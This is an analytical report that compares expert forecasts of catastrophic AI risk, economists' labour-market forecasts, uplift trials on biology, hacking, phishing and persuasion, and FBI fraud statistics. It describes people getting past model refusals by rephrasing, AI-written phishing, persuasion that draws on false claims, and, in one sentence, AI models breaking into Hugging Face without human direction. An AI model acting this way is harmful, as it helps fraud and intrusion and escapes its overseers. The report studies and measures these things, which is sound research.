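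The scale is hard to apply to job losses because it has columns for ten areas of harm, including deaths, property damage, privacy and democratic norms, but none for lost work. Experts had to rate unemployment under another column, most naturally "financial loss", where the catastrophic level starts at $100 billion and is also described as "economic collapse". Two million workers losing $50,000 each would reach $100 billion, but that is less than half of one per cent of a year's American output, far too little to make the economy collapse. An expert who went by the dollar figure would give a much higher probability than one who went by the phrase "economic collapse". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that sudden harms such as attacks may be easier to picture on their scale than gradual economic change, which could lower the figure for inequality.

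According to MIT FutureTech, the question asks how likely each level of harm is "to occur" from a given risk over the five years, so many small losses could add up to a catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion in five years, although only part of that is attributable to AI. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run with six experts because some estimates of current damage already exceeded it. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

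Saeri and colleagues number the severity levels from 1 to 5 and rank risks by their average level, which can produce a different order from ranking by expected harm. Weapons and cyberattacks score 3.49, as do dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, while concentration of power scores 3.47 and false information 3.44. But each level stands for a harm roughly a hundred times as large as the one below it. Suppose one risk is equally likely to cost $10 million (level 3) or $1 billion (level 4), and another has a 75% chance of costing $10 million and a 25% chance of costing $100 billion (level 5). Both score 3.5, but the expected loss is about $500 million for the first and $25 billion for the second, fifty times as much. Averaging the levels removes most of the weight of the worst outcomes, so the chance of catastrophe is more useful for judging which harm is largest.

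Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures like this, because the categories overlap and one event could set off another. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, says in the same press release that risks of this size would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That comparison needs some caution, because safety engineers would want to know real frequencies, and Saeri and colleagues say only that their percentages summarise what experts believe, not that they would match those frequencies.

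### What forecasters expect with slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, which used narrower questions than the Delphi study.

One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%. Assuming the event does happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

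The threshold of fifty deaths is low enough that a faulty AI system would meet it by bringing down one airliner. The 62% is best read as the chance that AI at some point causes a disaster large enough to make the news worldwide for a week or two. This is close to the chance of a catastrophe as the California and New York laws define it, though their threshold for damage is a hundred times lower.

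Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-enabled military systems came next, with transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon some way behind. The panel therefore considers malfunction at least as likely as crime to cause the first large AI disaster. The bioterrorism described in Gates's letter would presumably count as deliberate use of AI as a weapon, which is in the lower group. This order holds only for events of this size, because a pathogen could kill 50 people or 50 million, while a power failure could easily kill 50 but would have to be extraordinary to kill 50 million.

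The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, about 800 million, within five years. Forecasters answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers alongside the same experts' forecasts of cybercrime losses.

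| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 1.2 |
| The same, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.4 |
| The same, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

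Rapid progress raises the forecast of everyday crime by about half and the forecast chance of mass death at least fivefold. Someone who expects slow progress therefore has a much weaker case for putting catastrophe first than someone who expects rapid progress but otherwise agrees with them. Some case remains even under slow progress, because a 0.08% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 640,000 expected deaths. But that figure is no more reliable than the 0.08% estimate, and few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-1,250 chance from a one-in-12,500 chance.

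The median forecasts have cybercrime losses growing more slowly than in recent years, even if AI progress is rapid. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing by about 27% a year. They would have to grow by 14% a year to reach $46 billion in 2031, and by 22% a year to reach $70 billion, the median forecast for rapid progress. However, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in that scenario would reach $93 billion or more. The $24 billion gap between the two scenarios in 2031 understates the harm attributable to AI, because criminals have AI in both.

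Forecasters who disagreed about the risk of mass death mostly disagreed about what would happen before it. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The panel's own forecasts give this view limited support, since the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the terms of the question, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can act quickly.

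The median expert attributed two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale before 2100 to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Forecasters disagreed partly about what to attribute to AI. Those who gave it a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. But if generals used AI to plan a nuclear war they would have fought anyway, the deaths would not be attributable harm in the sense used here, even though AI was involved. The two-thirds figure may therefore overstate how much AI adds to the risk.

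### What economists expect

A third survey gives a good picture of economic dislocation, which these two do not, but it covers only the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a working paper by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

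The economists expected AI to become much more capable. On average, they gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI does coding tasks that would take a person five days and helps run laboratories with little supervision. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive and controls robots that work faster than people in homes and factories. Yet their forecasts for the economy stayed close to past trends, with growth of around 2.5% a year up to 2050.

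They explained this partly by arguing that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that some parts of the economy will go on needing people. Others pointed to shortages of chips and power, ageing populations and trade wars. Their reasoning is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, though most of them expect AI to advance a long way.

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year, which would make it about a quarter larger by 2050 than in the general forecast. The median forecast also has the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) falling from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The richest tenth of Americans hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a share they last held in 1939. These economists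 therefore expect rapid AI progress to bring both large gains and large losses, and whether the result is a net harm depends on who gets the gains.

The economists attributed roughly half of the fall in participation to AI, which the institute equates to 10 million jobs. That figure is a forecast for 2050, conditional on a scenario to which the same economists gave a one-in-seven chance. The institute counts one percentage point of participation as about 2.76 million people, so half of the fall to 2050, or 3.8 points, is about 10.5 million people, while half of the fall to 2030 is under 5 million. Spread over 25 years, the loss would be about 400,000 jobs a year.

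The loss could also be larger than this suggests. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for Congress, expects labour force participation to be about 62.2% in 2050, less than half a point below today's level. If half of the fall the economists forecast has nothing to do with AI, they expect ageing and other causes to lower participation by nearly four points. They may be more pessimistic than the CBO about the American workforce, or they may have attributed some of the fall they expect from AI to other causes.

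Falling participation is an imperfect measure of harm. Participation falls when a woman of 60 retires early because her shares have done well, just as it does when a clerk of 40 gives up looking for work, and it doesn't change when an accountant takes a new job at two-thirds of her old pay. The forecast unemployment rate of 6% in the rapid scenario is below the level that followed the financial crisis of 2008. The median forecast shows nothing like the mass unemployment that Gates fears, though the economists allow for the possibility, since their 80% range for participation in 2050 goes down to 45.5%.

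They were more confident about a remedy, with almost 72% supporting a programme to retrain people who leave jobs at high risk of automation. They expected it to raise participation in the rapid scenario by one point in 2030. If AI accounts for half of the fall in participation by 2030 too, the programme would undo more than half of AI's effect. They gave the government a 10% chance of adopting such a programme.

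### Why the figures differ so much

The Delphi panel put the chance that weapons and cyberattacks alone will cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21%. The institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe from any cause by then at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Weighting these two estimates by the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress, and counting everything else as slow, gives about 0.2%, roughly a hundredth of the Delphi figure.

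The obvious reason is that Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, while the institute sets the threshold at about 800 million. How much the stricter definition lowers the probability depends on how common the largest catastrophes are relative to smaller ones. If Bostrom's guess about weapons that can kill at least a million people is right, two in five would pass the higher threshold, so the probability would fall only by a factor of two or three. If the largest catastrophes are rarer than that, it could fall by a factor of a hundred or more.

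The Delphi definition also includes catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as losses of over $100 billion or a worldwide slide into authoritarian rule. The institute asked separately about democracy, and its median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. An expert with such an outcome in mind could give a high figure on the Delphi scale without expecting mass death.

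Differences in definition cannot fully explain the differences between the forecasts, even for the two most similar questions. The institute's smaller event requires 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, whatever the cause. The Delphi study has the same threshold for damage but requires 1 million deaths, so the institute's event ought to be more likely. Yet its implied chance by 2031 is about 16%, against 21% in the Delphi study for weapons and cyberattacks alone. Some of this gap could arise because only the Delphi study counts intangible harms and losses that build up over several years, but the way the questions were asked probably matters too.

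Saeri and colleagues report the mean of the experts' answers, and the institute reports the median. If seven experts give a 5% chance and three give 60%, the mean is 21.5% and the median is 5%. A few very worried people can account for most of a mean. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most sharply about the extremes, where the choice between mean and median has the greatest effect. But the median ignores how worried the minority is, and that minority may be right.

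The form of the question may also have raised the Delphi figures. An expert with no idea who divides 100 points evenly gives every level 20%, including catastrophe, and people asked to fill in several boxes tend to put something in each. This would help explain why even toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigations. The institute asked for the probability of one defined event, which makes it easier to answer with a fraction of 1%. But a forecaster who thinks an event is very unlikely may write down a very small number without much thought about how small it should be.

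Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts are specialists in AI risk without a tested record as forecasters. Earlier research found that such specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. That may be true of extinction, but for the event with 50 deaths, the institute's superforecasters gave a higher probability (70%) than the experts (62%).

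Finally, "business as usual" excludes new measures against AI risks, whereas the institute's forecasters could allow for laws and defences that people adopt when they expect harm. The Delphi figure with mitigations, 12%, is therefore fairer to compare with the institute's.

The Delphi study's ranking of harms is therefore more useful than its probabilities. The ranking is some evidence that specialists consider weapons and cyberattacks more likely than fraud to cause very large-scale harm, with economic harm either between those two and fraud or level with weapons. The institute's figures are better for the probability that AI kills a large part of humanity, because the event is well defined and the scenarios are separate, but nobody can yet check their accuracy.

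### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Some critics of such forecasts object more to their effect on the public than to their accuracy. They say talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is doing now, such as fraud, biased decisions and lost work. If they are right, giving priority to catastrophe would do some harm to the victims of misuse and economic disruption.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about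 catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

The result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI harms, but it is weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about both fraud and extinction, while a ministry with 20 specialists has to decide how many work on scams and how many on pathogens. Reading a few headlines in an online survey also differs from seeing years of news coverage, which might change what people regard as normal to worry about. Testing whether the critics' claim holds for governments would require tracking budgets, laws and staff over time.

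## Experiments on how much AI helps a lone attacker

Forecasts of harm from small malicious actors rely on guesses about how much AI would help one of them, and experiments can replace part of that guesswork with measurement. Researchers give volunteers a harmless task that resembles a crime, let some of them use AI, and compare the results. So far, AI has made a large difference to phishing, persuasion and answering biology questions on a computer. Its effect on laboratory work and on breaking into computer networks has been small or uncertain.

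### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners pick locks. They recruit 200 beginners and randomly choose 100 to get the chatbot, so that the two groups differ in other ways only by chance. If they compared people who already use chatbots with people who don't, the users might do better because they are younger or keener. The group without the chatbot can use the internet, since a real burglar already has a search engine. If 15 people with the chatbot and 10 without it open the lock, the uplift is 5 percentage points, which makes the success rate 1.5 times as high.

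The researchers also choose the main outcome before they start, and ideally record it in a public register. If they could choose among twenty outcomes afterwards, about one would look statistically significant by chance even if the chatbot had no effect. The person who inspects the locks should also not know which group opened them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word suggests that AI always helps. A chatbot that gives confident but wrong advice can leave people worse off than a search engine would.

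### Novices in a laboratory

For engineered pandemics, the most relevant question is whether AI can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers attended 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells, that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

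Of the 153 volunteers, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the volunteers had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

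The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, but nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that with so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

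They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the interval's upper limit makes it unlikely that the AI of mid-2025 tripled a beginner's chances. Other results also suggested a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of volunteers with AI than without it completed 21 of them. The volunteers with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

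If the three core tasks were independent, a gain of 1.42 times on each would compound to almost three times for the whole sequence. The same model estimated a gain of only 1.32 times for the sequence, probably because one task was a bottleneck. AI helped people grow cells, but no more people finished the DNA assembly task with AI than without it, and the sequence required both.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

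Many biologists would explain these results by tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing something. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a very small pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done laboratory biology, starts from the view that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge. In Hong and colleagues' study, both groups of volunteers rated YouTube, where they could watch someone's hands, as more helpful than any chatbot, which fits this view well.

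Other findings are hard to explain by a lack of tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires manual skill, yet more than half of the volunteers without AI learned to do it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. It was also the task where AI helped most clearly. The DNA task depended more on correct information, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for it. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the volunteers' conversations with the models and also found that the advice was frequently wrong. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

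Which explanation is right matters a great deal for the next few years, because newer models can correct older models' mistakes but manual skill improves only with practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, the trial probably understates how much current AI would help a beginner.

Only a new trial can settle this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the trial with mid-2025 models as its randomised evidence on laboratory work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months and says the main shortage is people who can run them, more than money.

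The trial was easier than a real attack in other respects. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and their volunteers did the tasks separately. A lone attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project, all without attracting attention.

### Biology on a screen

AI helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

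The models came from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so better AI does not explain the difference. However, this study's design is weaker than the trial's. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only some of the novices, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

AI is also particularly good at exam questions. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them, so some novices must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what the novice has learned, though that might not matter to an attacker who only needs the answer.

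Writing an attack plan is closer to a real attack than taking an exam is. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only public tools, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

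Gupta and colleagues counted the model's help as material only if it was statistically significant and raised grades by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Of the four fields, the help was material only for radiological weapons, and it was smallest for biological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards, the model's help was no longer material in any field.

The specialists also judged whether the model taught as well as an experienced teacher with a doctorate. It did so in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the kind of weapon. In three of the four fields, this expert-level teaching improved people's plans little or not at all, because people with a search engine wrote plans that were nearly as good. A company that looked only at its model's answers would have found the results alarming in all four fields.

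These results are hard to reconcile with the fourfold gain on exam questions, unless knowing more facts does little to improve a plan as a whole. Graders may also struggle to tell a workable plan from one that only sounds plausible, and nobody can check their grades by carrying out the attacks.

### Breaking into computer networks

Hacking needs no laboratory, so AI might help with it as much as with exam questions. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to test this. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish and half the participants had access to AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

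Most differences in completed attacks were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

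The models' safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had requests refused, and 40% of that half had to rephrase their request at least three times. A criminal with an unrestricted model might therefore gain more than these participants did. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the safety filters were off.

A bigger reason for caution is that the trial measures AI as an assistant. A person who knows little about networks may be the weak part of the team, as the novices were in Zhang and colleagues' study, and an attacker who hands the whole job to AI would remove that weakness. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human hacker directing them. Researchers can detect that kind of ability with tests in which AI works alone, and can repeat the tests for each new model without recruiting anyone. These tests don't show whether a criminal would get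 access to the model and choose a target it could defeat.

### Phishing and persuasion

In fraud, AI can already do all of the attacker's work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested personalised phishing emails on people. An AI tool researched each person, found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases, and then wrote the email.

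| Emails | People who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with a human's help | 56% |

How much AI helps depends on the attacker's skill. Someone who could otherwise only have sent the control emails gets four and a half times as many clicks with AI. A skilled fraudster gets no more clicks per email, but he can send far more emails. If he needs 20 minutes to research and write each one himself, he can send 24 in an eight-hour day and expect about 13 clicks. Software that sends 2,400 at the same click rate would get about 1,300.

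After a click, the victim still has to type in a password or send money for the theft to succeed. The study also used models that are now about two years old. Studies from the year before had found that AI needed a person's help to match experts, so AI had improved quickly.

Very few experiments can ethically measure how much money a scam takes from people, but one on charity fundraising comes fairly close. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants had a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was human, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A third group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

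Compared with the neutral chat, the professionals raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later and could not detect either effect. A short-lived effect is less useful to a charity that wants regular donors, but it can be enough for a swindler, who needs each victim to pay only once.

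Earlier experiments in the same series suggest that AI's advantage comes from the length and speed of its replies. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted people's opinions on British policies 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. This would help a swindler, who can make as many false claims as he likes.

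The threefold advantage may not carry over directly to fraud. The donors were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, the charity was real, and they could lose at most £1. A stranger who asks for £5,000 must first get a reply and then overcome suspicion that hardly arises with Save the Children.

### Why the results differ by field

Once AI can write one good phishing email, it can write a million. Each costs almost nothing, and most can fail without hurting the sender. AI's main advantage in the persuasion experiments was also how much it could write, and how fast. Speed and volume help much less in a laboratory. Getting advice quickly doesn't make cells grow faster, a failed attempt uses up materials and days of work, and a beginner may not be able to tell what went wrong. Even after one person succeeds, the next still needs a laboratory, materials and practice.

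Hacking is somewhere in between. Code is easy to copy, but an attack on a particular network takes a series of steps, and a beginner can get stuck at any of them. The RAND trial measured whether beginners could get through those steps with a chatbot's help, but not what happens when a skilled criminal uses AI to build a tool and sells it to hundreds of beginners, who then need very little skill of their own. A small uplift per beginner is therefore less reassuring in hacking than in biology.

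### From test scores to estimated harm

None of these experiments estimates the amount of harm. Murray and colleagues try to do so for cyberattacks, using the four-factor model described earlier. They start from estimates for a given scenario without AI. They then take AI's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks, and ask experts how an AI with those scores would change each factor. They attribute the resulting increase in expected harm to AI.

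A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the experts. Suppose an AI system solves half the tasks in a test, and two experts disagree only about how much such a system would raise the success rate.

| | Without AI | With AI, first expert | With AI, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 6% |
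| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $500,000 | $900,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Attributable to AI | | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |

The two experts saw the same test score, yet one estimate of attributable harm is more than three times the other. They had to use judgement to convert the score into a success rate and to estimate the number of attackers, which a hacking test doesn't measure. Murray and colleagues give uncertainty ranges for their estimates, which helps, but ranges based on experts' opinions can be too narrow if the experts all share the same mistake.

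Uplift trials could replace some of these judgements. If novices with AI complete a certain kind of attack 1.5 times as often as novices without it, an analyst can use that ratio to estimate how much AI would raise novices' success rate in a similar scenario. This is difficult in practice. The RAND trial had 157 participants, which was too few to give a precise figure for even the easiest attack. Tests can also become too easy to show which of two models is more dangerous, because both solve every task.

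Despite these weaknesses, the model helps identify what to measure next. In the example, the experts disagree only about the chance of success, so a good trial of that would be more useful than another survey about damage.

### Who would try, and who would stop them

Researchers recruited the volunteers in these experiments, so the results can't show how many people want to do harm. The number of extra attacks depends on that figure. If AI doubled a would-be poisoner's chance of success from 10% to 20%, it would add one expected attack among ten such people and a hundred among a thousand. AI could also lead more people to make a serious attempt, even if it hardly changes the share who succeed, because in both the laboratory and the hacking trial it helped most in the early stages, where a beginner might otherwise give up.

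Volunteers may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. There are fewer of them than beginners, but they start much closer to being dangerous. A fanatic would also work longer than a student paid by the hour. These differences could make the trials understate the danger, while the ready-made laboratory could make them overstate it. GovAI concludes that nobody yet knows which error is larger.

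Forecasters expect even a large uplift in novices' laboratory success to come with a smaller increase in the risk of an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The smaller increase makes sense if many outbreaks would come from accidents or from experts who don't need the help, and if most novices would still fail at something the trial leaves out.

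These experiments also lacked a defender who learns from each attack, as a bank might by holding payments that resemble an earlier scam. The phishing study argues that AI strengthens attackers' incentives far more than it helps defenders. That may be true, but the study's click rates are not evidence for it, because they don't measure how well defenders could respond.

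## Crime statistics and incident databases

Experiments don't measure what criminals actually take, so that evidence has to come from victims. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the losses (4.3%).

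The report, published on 6 April 2026, was the first in the centre's 25 years to have a section on AI (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*). The FBI had no AI label in earlier years, so these figures cannot yet show a trend.

Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from investment fraud, in which victims lose very large sums, and which makes up about a fifth of AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

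| Crime | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
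| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to send them money. The figure of zero for ransomware losses is misleading because it leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount. The FBI's full list of crime types accounts for only 13,496 AI complaints, which leaves almost 8,900 without a type.

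People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the $893 million, or 39%. They accounted for 37% of all cybercrime losses, so these figures are little evidence that AI has shifted fraud towards older people.

### What the AI label counts

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it refers to AI. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such labels. The definition does not require evidence that the criminal used AI, so the label depends heavily on what the victim wrote.

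The count of AI-labelled complaints can be too low because it relies on victims mentioning AI. A man who believes he spent three months messaging a woman has no reason to mention AI, even if a chatbot wrote every word. As chatbots become more convincing, fewer victims will notice them, so labelled complaints could fall even as criminals use AI more. The FBI compares the $632 million of AI-labelled investment losses with total investment losses of over $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the same gap would exist if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

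The count can also be too high, because scammers often use the promise of AI to attract victims. Some advertise an AI trading program that does not exist. A victim who mentions the program is counted as referring to AI, even if the scammers used none.

Even when criminals used AI, they might have stolen the money without it. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to write to the victims. If a gang gives these workers a chatbot and steals the same amount as before, the losses involve AI but are not attributable to it.

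SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade press article, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It may well be a minimum for losses in frauds that involved AI in some way, but the losses that AI caused could be smaller. The FBI's figures are compatible with widely different estimates of those losses. If criminals used AI in half of the $17.7 billion of online fraud that the FBI recorded, and a fifth of the losses in those cases would not have happened without it, AI would have caused about $1.8 billion of losses. If they used AI only in the labelled cases, the same fifth would come to less than $180 million.

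### Victims who never complain, and firms that sell protection

Most fraud victims never complain to an official body. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) cites American surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims had complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. If that still holds, there are about twenty victims for each complaint. Total losses are probably less than twenty times the reported $893 million (nearly $18 billion), because someone who has lost $100,000 is probably much more likely to complain than someone who has lost $50.

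England and Wales partly avoid this problem with an official survey that asks a random sample of households whether they have been victims of fraud, including fraud they never reported. The survey uses a different method from the FBI's, so their totals are not directly comparable. A survey doesn't solve the problem of attribution either, because victims who didn't notice that a chatbot was involved won't tell the interviewer about it.

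Security companies publish much more dramatic numbers. Those listed by Mengesha and colleagues include a fourfold rise in deepfakes (AI-made images, video or voices that imitate real people) detected worldwide from 2023 to 2024, and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts on contact centres from 2024 to 2025. A 1,300% rise means fourteen times as many attempts, which could be an increase from 5 to 70 or from 5,000 to 70,000. A company that counts what its own software detects will also find more if it gains customers or improves the software. Counts of attempts also don't measure losses, because most attempts fail.

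Projections of AI fraud that extend growth rates like these deserve even less weight. Extending fourteenfold annual growth for two more years gives almost 200 times as many attempts, regardless of what criminals actually do. The companies making these projections also sell protection against the fraud they predict. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to prefer forecasts of a published total that anyone can check later, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of the FBI figure.

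### What the incident databases contain

Police figures cover only crime, while the AI Incident Database covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

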